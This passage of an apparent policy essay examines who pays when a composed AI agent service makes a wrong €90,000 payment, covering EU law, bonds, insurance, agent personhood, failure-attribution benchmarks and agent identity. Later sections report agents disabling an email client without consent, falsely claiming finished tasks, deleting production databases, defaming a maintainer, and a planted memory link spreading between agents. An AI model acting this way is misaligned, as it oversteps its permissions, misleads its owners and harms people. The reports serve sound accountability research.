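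This seems a fair division of labour, but B does not have to adopt a fix that A sends. If B ignores it, every other firm that uses the model may have to find and repair the same fault. The Act also allows for voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source components. Firms that depend on a component could finance such a programme together.

The duty also may not cover a model that reads €9,000 as €90,000, because that error makes the model unreliable but is not necessarily a cybersecurity flaw. The duty also depends on how A delivers its service. The Act covers software products and the remote processing they need to work, but a service that the clinic uses entirely through a web browser may fall under a separate EU directive on network security.

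### When no firm ships it

Manufacturers must make these checks when they integrate components during design and development. A's engineers could have checked B's model then, but the orchestrator didn't find C's tool until the middle of a task.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive leaves a similar gap, because A is responsible for C's tool only if A consented to the connection. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. This gives A a better defence than the articles alone might suggest. An injured patient could answer that A did much more than make a connection possible, because it built a program to search for tools, choose one and connect to it. That is a strong answer, but no court has yet ruled on it.

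Now suppose A does not exist. The clinic's IT manager downloads a free orchestrator, B's model and a free payment tool, and connects them on the clinic's own computers. Nobody has sold the combination, so no manufacturer has a duty to repair it, and all three publishers may be exempt. The clinic has the code and can fix a fault itself if it has the skill. An injured patient can sue the clinic for carelessness. Responsibility therefore passes to the user, which is tolerable for an organization with an IT department but much less so for someone who runs the same tools at home and loses their savings.

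The reply fails completely if somebody puts the combination on a blockchain as an unchangeable program and has no further involvement, because no firm sells it and no user can repair it. Someone could publish a corrected copy, but the faulty original would keep running for anyone who still used it.

The law may even discourage developers from keeping their programs upgradable. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that after *Van Loon*, keeping a DAO's programs upgradable may expose those programs to sanctions. Yet some legislation requires a DAO's programs to be upgradable, and a victim would want that too.

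Legislators could protect volunteers without rewarding developers who give up control of their programs. B published a file that anyone can correct, so other people can still repair it if B is exempt. When a developer launches a program that handles other people's money and then gives up the power to change it, nobody can repair it. The developer still chose to release it in that form, and a court could ask whether it was careless to launch the program without any means of stopping it.

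## The view that bonds, insurance or a fund should pay

The clinic may have a perfect legal claim and still find nobody worth suing. A may be bankrupt, B and D's token holders may use pseudonyms, and C's tool may be an unchangeable program whose developer has vanished. Supporters of this view want somebody to set money aside before anything goes wrong, so that the clinic gets paid even if nobody can find the culprit or establish fault.

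The money could come from a bond each contributor deposits, from compulsory insurance, from a fund the whole industry pays into, or from the agent's own assets.

### Who decides that a contributor loses its bond

*Staking* means depositing money, usually cryptocurrency, that the depositor will lose if it breaks the rules. C might have to lock €50,000 in a blockchain program before D's registry would list its tool. If the tool were found to have done harm, the program would take some or all of the deposit, which blockchain developers call *slashing*. The clinic would not need to know C's name or sue it, because the program would already hold the money.

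The program can't determine whether a payment was wrongful. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a blockchain cannot establish whether a model reasoned correctly or whether it was safe to use a tool. The difficulty of getting reliable facts about the outside world onto a blockchain is called the *oracle problem*. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, expects agents to make it worse, because one agent's work may be checked by another automated system that nobody can take to court. In the clinic's case, the blockchain could show that €90,000 had moved, but it couldn't show that the payment was made without anyone at the clinic agreeing to it.

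Somebody therefore has to make the finding. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called ETHOS, in which independent verifiers with good reputations check an agent's records and a blockchain program then carries out the decision. The people who validate incoming data stake tokens, which they lose if they approve false data. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separating the agents that do the work from those that judge it, and sending difficult cases to a "Judicial DAO". Ruan works for the foundation developing this system and its token.

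Kleros, a blockchain court that already decides disputes, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token. The losing side can appeal by paying for another vote by a larger jury. Kleros rewards jurors who vote with the majority and takes tokens from the rest, so jurors have a reason to vote as they expect the others to. That usually means following the evidence, but it may also mean following a popular prejudice. Somebody who bought enough tokens could also outvote the honest jurors. If D's token holders judged the clinic's case, they would have an interest in blaming C's tool rather than their own registry.

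### How large the bond must be

A bond deters cheating only if the cheat expects to lose more than they gain. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for exposing false records in supply chains, shows how large the bond must be. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the probability of being caught and *S* the bond. A cheat who keeps the gain when caught can expect to make *g* − *pS*, so the bond must be larger than *g*/*p*. If the victim can take the gain back when the cheat is caught, the bond need only exceed *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

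Suppose that C could make €20,000 in secret commissions by letting bad payments through, and that it has a 30% chance of being caught.

| Chance of being caught | Bond needed if C keeps the gain | Bond needed if C must return it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | €133,333 | €113,333 |
| 30% | €66,667 | €46,667 |
| 67% | €29,851 | €9,851 |

*ECO/CPO-DAG* treats the larger figure, here €66,667, as the safer one to design for. But nobody knows the true chance of detection in advance. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, puts it anywhere from 33% to 67% at one of its levels of checking. A designer who assumed 67% when the true chance was 33% would ask for less than half the bond needed. If C colluded with the agent meant to check it, and this halved the chance of detection to 15%, the necessary bond would double.

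Even if the clinic received the whole €66,667, it would still be €23,333 short. The size of a deterrent bond depends on what a cheat gains, which may be much less than the victim loses. One bond may also have to cover many victims. If C's tool had made the same mistake for forty clinics in one week, each would receive only €1,667. In the original case C did not cheat and gained nothing from the payment, so a bond could not have deterred anything and would only have provided a fairly small sum for the clinic.

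D could demand a €90,000 bond from everyone, but many honest contributors would leave. If C could earn 5% on its money elsewhere, the bond would cost it €4,500 a year, so a tool that brings in €3,000 would not be worth offering. B, which has only €5,000, could not post the bond at all. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns that very high stakes could defeat their own purpose by making honest work unprofitable, but it leaves a full analysis to later research.

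Xu's partial answer is to let agents stake their reputation instead of money and to require larger stakes from those with a poor record. B could then take part if it had somehow already earned a reputation, but forfeiting that reputation would not give the clinic any money.

Contributors may also refuse to post bonds they could lose through someone else's wrongdoing. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) studies a market in which several suppliers are paid to produce the same mathematical proof, and an attack could make all of them lose their collateral, including those who delivered. It suggests keeping the collateral small, or naming a few suppliers and taking their collateral only if all of them fail. Both measures reasonably protect suppliers, but small collateral leaves even less money for a victim.

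### Insurers that pay first and recover later

Insurance can cover a loss that no single contributor could afford to deposit. Suppose that 1,000 assemblers each have a one-in-200 chance per year of causing a €90,000 loss. An insurer can expect five claims a year, totalling €450,000, and could cover them by charging each assembler a little over €450, plus its costs.

Once the insurer has paid the clinic, it can take over the clinic's right to sue anyone else responsible (*subrogation*). A's insurer would pay the €90,000 and then try to recover some of it from C. It would be much better at this than the clinic, since it can afford experts and may have seen the same payment tool in ten other claims.

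However, ordinary liability insurance pays only if the policyholder is liable, so the clinic would still need to show that A is liable. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the likely dispute, in which a business blames the agent's developer and the developer replies that the customer set the agent up wrongly. Legislators could avoid this by requiring A's insurer to pay whether or not A was at fault. Alternatively, the clinic could insure against its own losses, but it would then pay for risks that other people create.

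Xu considers three ways to make someone answer for an agent. A human or corporate sponsor could bear full liability, every agent could carry insurance priced by its reputation, safety certificates and history, or the agent could post a stake. Xu recommends starting with sponsors and moving gradually to insurance and stakes "as the ecosystem matures".

Xu objects that sponsors would keep tight control over their agents to limit their liability, which would hold the agents back. The clinic would probably see that as an advantage. The gradual move also puts victims at risk, because Xu gives no test for when agents are ready to do without a sponsor. If A dropped out before insurers offered adequate cover, the clinic would be worse off than under today's law.

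ETHOS would set insurance requirements according to an agent's risk. High-risk agents, such as those in healthcare, would need a registered legal entity, compulsory insurance and frequent audits. Moderate-risk agents would need insurance and periodic audits. For minimal-risk agents, insurance would be optional and the operator would be liable. Chaffer and colleagues also want individuals to be able to insure their own agents, for example against a personal assistant making a large payment outside its limits. They acknowledge that ETHOS is an untested concept and suggest trying it first in an industry such as finance.

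### What insurers cover and exclude

Both plans work only if insurers will sell the cover. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers are now ending this cover, much as they excluded hacking from general policies twenty years ago and then sold separate cyber insurance.

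In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out all three:

| ISO form | What it removes from cover if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
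| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

A lawyer who defends insurance disputes told Jergler that more and more insurers are asking state regulators to let them use these forms. The definition of generative AI is broad. Lyons describes it as any machine-based system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

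These exclusions would matter most to the patient injured after A's service ordered the wrong part for an infusion pump, because A's insurer could refuse to pay for the injury if A's policy contained CG 40 47. They matter less to the clinic, whose loss is purely financial, because general liability policies rarely cover such losses. A would have to claim for that loss under its professional liability or cyber insurance.

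Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most are clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. But these policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can do great damage with access its owner gave it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of PocketOS, a software firm whose coding agent deleted its production databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026, without any attack or malware. The clinic's loss is of the same kind. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may not count an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed.

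Specialist policies are starting to fill this gap. Armilla, which arranges AI insurance through the Lloyd's market, works with the insurer Chaucer to offer cover for harmful agent actions where no cyber event has occurred. Total limits are $25 million or more per organization. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a similar product for small and medium-sized firms. A could therefore probably buy insurance against a loss like the clinic's, but it is not required to.

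### When one component fails in a thousand services

The insurer with 1,000 assemblers could charge each about €450 because it expected only five of them to have a claim. If all 1,000 use the same model and a bad update leads to a claim from every one of them on the same day, the insurer owes €90 million.

The most serious objection to relying on private insurance is that it may exclude the failures that would hurt the most people. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build. It advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at these providers because such losses are currently uninsurable. That may be sensible for the insurers, but it would leave the clinic without cover for such a failure. Trout's company sells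 insurance for AI agents, which makes this admission about the limits of insurance more persuasive.

For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest other sources of money. AI developers could own a *mutual*, an insurer that belongs to its policyholders. Investors could buy *catastrophe bonds*, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The government could also agree to pay losses above a certain amount.

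American nuclear power already has such an arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. The insurance also covers designers and suppliers, and after a serious enough accident the operator can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Victims therefore don't have to work out which firm was to blame. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet required the operators' joint contributions.

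D could copy the idea by making the owner of each of 400 listed payment tools promise to pay up to €5,000 after a disaster. That would raise up to €2 million, enough to compensate 22 clinics. But unlike a nuclear operator, which can't easily abandon its licence and power station, an anonymous tool owner could leave the registry and come back under another name. D would therefore need to collect the money in advance, perhaps through a fee of €0.20 per payment. A million payments a year would bring in €200,000, enough to compensate two clinics.

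### An agent with its own assets

A more radical proposal is to let victims claim against the agent itself. The philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the theory of *group agency*, sees companies as a model. List told Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, that a group can be an agent only if it has some representation of its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A well-organized company meets all three conditions, and a court can make it pay for harm even if no employee is to blame. List asks whether the law should fill the same gap in liability for AI systems, or treat the harm they do like an avalanche, for which nobody is liable.

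The clinic's four owners are not a group agent, but their software might be one while it runs, because it keeps track of invoices, aims to supply the clinic and makes payments. However, it exists as a group for only a few seconds and owns nothing. List notes that a court can take a company's assets, but that it is unclear what a court could take from an AI system.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote. The paper focuses on whether an agent is *addressable*, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it, and not on whether it is conscious or really a person.

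Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues would let courts seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software in the same way. They also draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, which capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance that an agent must have before it can trade.

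One option is to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could outlive its owner, and owners can also hide. In such a case, an agent's €90,000 of registered capital would give the clinic a source of compensation.

The comparison with ships has a weakness, because a ship can be sold for a lot of money but a copy of freely available software is worth almost nothing. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the agent's registration, its right to do business, could be seized instead. Taking that away might stop the next wrong payment, but it would compensate the clinic only if somebody wanted to buy the registration.

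Owners could also abuse the arrangement. A could put its orchestrator in a separate entity with €1,000, keep the profits elsewhere and tell the clinic to sue the entity. As with a DAO's legal wrapper, the clinic would have someone to sue but might be unable to recover from anyone with money. Leibo and colleagues recognize a related trick, in which a penalized agent copies itself and starts again under a new identity. They propose attaching a substantial stake to each identity, recording which agent created which, and having the providers of large models refuse service to agents without valid credentials. Refusing service would not stop an agent running on a downloaded copy of B's model.

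The abuse is easier to prevent if the agent's assets add to its owner's liability instead of replacing it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the scholar Baeyaert, which would give AI limited recognition in particular fields and leave ultimate liability with humans. The EU has dropped the idea of "electronic personhood", while Argentina's government has considered legal status for companies run by AI. Chaffer and colleagues imagine legal entities that would shift responsibility from developers to the AI system, but they call the implications worrisome and say that developers and operators remain accountable first.

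### Payment without repair

The clinic could receive its €90,000 while C's tool kept accepting second-hand approvals. If an industry fund with a flat fee covered the loss, C would hardly be affected.

Insurers reply that they can require repairs. Fortune (2025) reports that Trout's company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sets a safety standard, uses independent auditors who try to make an agent fail, and charges less for safer systems. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to help customers fix faults, and to encourage or require a structured report on the causes of a major claim before settling it. An insurer that had paid the clinic could refuse to renew A's policy until A labelled outsiders' claims and asked for confirmation of large payments.

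That would work for A, which is the insurer's customer. C is not a customer unless the law requires it to have insurance too, so A's insurer could only sue C or tell A to avoid C's tool. Insurers may also struggle to tell which agents are safe. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Past claims are a poor guide because the length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Trout and colleagues would therefore set premiums partly by testing each system's current performance. A test of the clinic's service would have to include C's tool, which the orchestrator had not yet found when A bought its policy.

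## Can the cause of the harm be established?

Rules that divide responsibility more finely depend more on finding the cause. If the law made A answer for the whole service, the clinic would need to show little more than that the service paid out €90,000 without the clinic's consent. But to collect a 40% share from C, or to take C's bond, somebody would have to work out what C's tool contributed to the loss.

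| Who pays | What somebody must first establish |
|---|---|
| The assembler | That the service caused the loss |
| Every contributor, for the whole loss | That each defendant's component helped to cause it |
| Every contributor, for its own share | How much each component contributed |
| The platform's token holders | That the platform's rules helped to cause it |
| A contributor who forfeits a bond | Which component broke the rules |
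| A no-fault insurer or fund | That the loss happened and falls within the cover |

A legal presumption can reduce what the clinic has to prove. But the owners would still need to know the cause to divide the loss among themselves, whether by the Shapley value or another method, and somebody has to know it to prevent another wrong payment.

### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers a precise test for whether a mistake caused a failure. It treats a run of a multi-agent system as a series of steps, with one agent acting at each. A mistaken step in a failed run is a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct one makes the task succeed, when the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps can adjust.

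Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* of a run *τ* is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, where *τ*′ is the run with that step corrected. A run may have several decisive mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues count the agent that made the earliest one as responsible for the failure.

Suppose B's model misreads a €9,000 invoice as €90,000, and A's orchestrator then puts the wrong reference number on the payment. Correcting the reference number would still leave the clinic €81,000 out of pocket, while correcting the amount would prevent that loss, so B's misreading is the decisive error.

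To test whether language models could find such errors, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were questions that required web searches and other tools. Three human experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The researchers then tested the models with three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, and repeatedly splitting it to pick the half more likely to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

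The experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or a little under half an hour per failure. That much expert time costs little compared with a €90,000 loss, so a court could easily afford to have people do the work. Automatic attribution matters more when the loss is €50, or when a blockchain program is supposed to take somebody's bond within minutes.

### What investigators lose without the inputs

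The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that developers could not reliably identify the error from such logs in at least 21% of the cases. The researchers therefore ran three agent systems themselves and recorded every input, output, tool call and configuration. Of 380 runs, 220 failed, and these make up the TraceElephant benchmark. The researchers also kept working copies of the systems so that an investigator could re-run a task from a chosen step.

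| What the investigating model had | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and a system to re-run | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

In all four cases the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. A court would often have something like the correct answer, since the clinic can say that it never approved the payment.

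The third row is probably closest to a composed service. A can see what C's tool returned, but not what the tool found in D's registry or which rule it applied.

Human experts did not fully agree on these cases either. Their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then resolved the uncertain cases together. So some of a model's "errors" may be answers a reasonable expert would have given.

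Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator. The investigating model found the right step in 52% of the failures that began late in a run and 8% of those that began early. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a badly assigned task may cause no visible trouble until much later. An orchestrator's choice of component is often one of these early steps.

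### Results from October 2026

Newer models do much better on the original Who&When logs, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several from OpenAI and Anthropic. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
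|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages seem to come from a test on about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes a result by over three points. Even so, the best step accuracy Zhang and colleagues reported on the long logs in 2025 was 8.77%. A liability rule based on the assumption that machines can't find causes may soon need revision.

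Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads a log. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier picked the failing step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model directly. The model had evidently computed useful information that it didn't use in its answer, so there is room for improvement.

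Another approach is to trace how an error spreads. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) describes a method that starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the earlier outputs it relied on. A language model marks where an error entered, changed or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. With GPT-4o, a much older model, the method found the right agent in 74.1% of the long logs and the right step in 32.8%. On the short logs, it found the right agent in 66.7% and the right step in 50.0%.

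In this method, a model predicts whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, and no one re-runs the task to check. When several corrections would have worked, the method also uses fixed rules to assign responsibility, for instance to choose between the agent that wrote a bad plan and the one that carried it out. Much of a dispute between owners would be about that choice.

All these runs were failed tasks, and the researchers had the complete logs. No money was at stake, and no owner had a reason to withhold a log or give a misleading answer. Four owners in a dispute would have such reasons, which could make attribution harder. But a court can question C's engineers under oath, which no benchmark allows.

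The figures give a clearer reason to be cautious about automatic penalties. If D's program took the bond of whichever component the best full-trace method in TraceElephant identified as the cause, it would penalize the wrong component about one time in three.

### Several steps that would each have saved the money

A warning from B's model, a question from A's orchestrator and a signature check in C's tool would each have prevented the clinic's loss, so it had no single decisive error.

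The two benchmarks would treat this case differently. If a missing warning counts as a mistake, Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the earliest step, B's summary. That would make B responsible even though its summary was accurate and B had the least to do with the payment. If it doesn't count, because nobody had asked B's model for a warning, the next candidate is A.

Chen and colleagues use another definition in TraceElephant. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking each component's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses it, they blame the checker. Under this rule, the clinic's loss is attributed to C if C's tool was supposed to check approvals. Otherwise, A had the last real chance to stop the payment. But the loss came about because nobody had ever decided whose job it was to check approvals.

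An investigator who reads only the trace would miss causes that came before the run. D's token holders wrote the registry's listing rules long before the clinic's payment, and somebody at A decided during development to let the orchestrator find its own tools.

It would be more useful to report every step whose correction would have prevented the loss, along with the design decisions behind those steps. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use already yields all of these decisive errors, but they keep only the earliest. A court could then decide which of the people responsible for those steps and decisions should have acted differently, which can't be determined from a log.

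### But-for causes and substantial factors

Courts start from a similar question, whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Unlike the benchmarks, this *but-for* test allows more than one cause. If A, B and C were all careless, all three are but-for causes of the clinic's loss. But the court must first find that each was careless, and B's accurate summary makes B careless only if a careful developer would have trained the model to add a warning.

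Under the test, neither of two events counts as a cause of the harm if each would have been enough alone, as with the two stolen copies of the clinic's password. American courts developed the *substantial factor* test partly for such cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have caused it anyway.

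California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. A jury could use this test to find B and D not liable, on the ground that an accurate summary and an accurate listing contributed too little. That might well be fair, but it would rest on the jury's judgement, not on a measurement. The Restatement (Third) of Torts dropped substantial factor as a general test, partly because it is so vague, and returned to the but-for test, with a special rule for cases where each of several causes was enough to produce the harm by itself.

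Language models make causation harder to establish because they may respond differently to the same message. Suppose experts add a warning to B's summary and run a copy of the service 100 times, and the orchestrator stops the payment in 70 of those runs. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, so the missing warning would count as a cause. If the orchestrator stopped the payment in only 40 runs, B would probably escape liability, although a warning would have given the clinic a 40% chance of keeping its money.

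The experiment also requires the same version of each part. A has a copy of B's model that stays unchanged, but C runs its tool on its own servers and may have changed it soon after the clinic complained.

### Full logs without agreement on fault

Better records would not end every argument. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner pressed it to protect a secret contained in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting the email, so it disabled its email client without the owner's consent.

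The researchers had the conversation logs and knew everyone's identity, yet they did not say who was at fault. They list the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers whose framework gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility under current designs is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable", and that it becomes harder to trace when one agent's action sets off another's.

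In another of their cases, an outsider planted a link in one agent's memory to a document of rules that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent then sent the link to a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had caused a loss, its log would have led back to the first agent, but the outsider might have changed the rules by then. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, describe the general problem, in which an error passes through several rounds of interaction and the later failures hide where it began.

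The study was exploratory, and the researchers were trying to provoke failures. It shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

### Records that several owners can rely on

In the clinic case, A has its messages, C knows its own rule, and D's blockchain shows which agents were registered that day. B has no evidence because its model ran on A's computers. Zhu and colleagues point out that participants in an open network can't assume they share an audit system, and that even a successful task may leave no reliable record for a later dispute.

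To combine their records, the owners would first need a shared number for the task. C may process thousands of payments a day, and without such a number an expert would have to match its records to A's by amount and time. Every component has to pass the original number on, because if C's tool calls a currency-exchange agent run by a fifth company, a number shared only by A and C won't identify the task in that agent's records.

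Each handoff also needs a signed record. A digital signature shows which cryptographic key signed a message and whether anyone has altered the message since. If A's orchestrator signs the message "the supplier states that the payment is approved" and C's tool signs a receipt for it, C can't later claim that it received "the clinic approves the payment". The signatures would not show that the supplier was telling the truth.

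These records should come from the software around the agent, not from the agent's own account of its work. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues saw agents report finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

The owners' clocks also have to agree. Suppose A's log shows the orchestrator sending its request at 10:00:04, but C's log shows the payment leaving at 10:00:02. Either C paid before anyone asked it to, or one of the clocks is wrong. Firms can synchronize their clocks or include in each message a *hash*, a digital fingerprint of the previous message. C's receipt would then contain the hash of A's request, which shows that the request came first even if the clocks are wrong.

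None of this helps if somebody deletes the records too soon. A clinic that checks its accounts every quarter may not notice a wrong payment for three months, and C may keep detailed logs for only 30 days. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an injured person normally has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Keeping every message for that long could be expensive, so owners might keep full records only for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. They would also need to keep the version of each model and tool that took part.

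Finally, someone must be allowed to read the records. C may not want to reveal its fraud checks, since the details would help thieves, and the clinic's messages may contain patients' names. A court can appoint an expert to examine the logs in confidence. C could also publish a hash of each log on D's blockchain on the day of the event. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if C has kept the log, the expert can later use the hash to confirm that C has handed over the original.

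### A common format for logs

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for what software records about its own activity. If A and C both used its format for agents, an expert could combine their logs without first working out what each firm's labels meant.

The format has grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the additions by version, including details of tool calls, a vocabulary for the Model Context Protocol, and separate record types for a call to a remote agent and for an agent that runs inside the same program. Separating the two agent records is especially useful in a composed service, because a remote call is often where one owner's control ends and another's begins.

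But the format is still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is marked "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI formats to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. A firm that adopts the formats now may have to change its logs later. A common format also does not oblige C to keep a log, sign it or show it to the clinic.

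### Who is behind the agent

Even a perfect trace may end at an agent whose owner nobody can find. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. According to Willison (2026), the account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, and the agent replied with a link to its blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

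Shambaugh investigated with a reader's help. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours into that period. He took this as good evidence that it was acting on its own at the time. He could not determine from the public record whether somebody had instructed it beforehand to retaliate, or who that might be. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

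The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment", apologized, and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. He left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

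Shambaugh knew what the agent did and roughly when, but if he had wanted to sue, he would not have known whom to name. He did not know which model companies to ask for records, and each company's records would have covered only part of what happened. He has since called for rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up agent identity the same month. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), considers a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In its announcement, NIST (2026) also asked about auditing and *non-repudiation*, which means preventing someone from later denying that they sent a message or took an action. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing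 Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and takes further feedback on a rolling basis. So far, there is no standard that a court could expect A or C to have followed.

### What the ERC-8004 registries record

By 13 May 2026, Xiong and colleagues counted about 173,000 registrations in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains:

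| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the registrations led to an agent that somebody could contact, and many of the rest were placeholders. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents.

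The reviews are a poor guide to an agent's conduct. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and rate the agent from there. Making or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. Reviewers may attach proof that they paid for a service, but they don't have to.

The third registry, which would record independent checks of an agent's work, had not launched on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it held so little data.

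Each registered agent has a permanent number and belongs to a wallet, and its owner can sell it like any other token. The main weakness for the clinic is that the blockchain would show which wallet owned the agent on the day of the payment, but not whose wallet it was. The blockchain also stores only links and hashes, so the agent's description may disappear if the owner stops paying for the website that hosts it.

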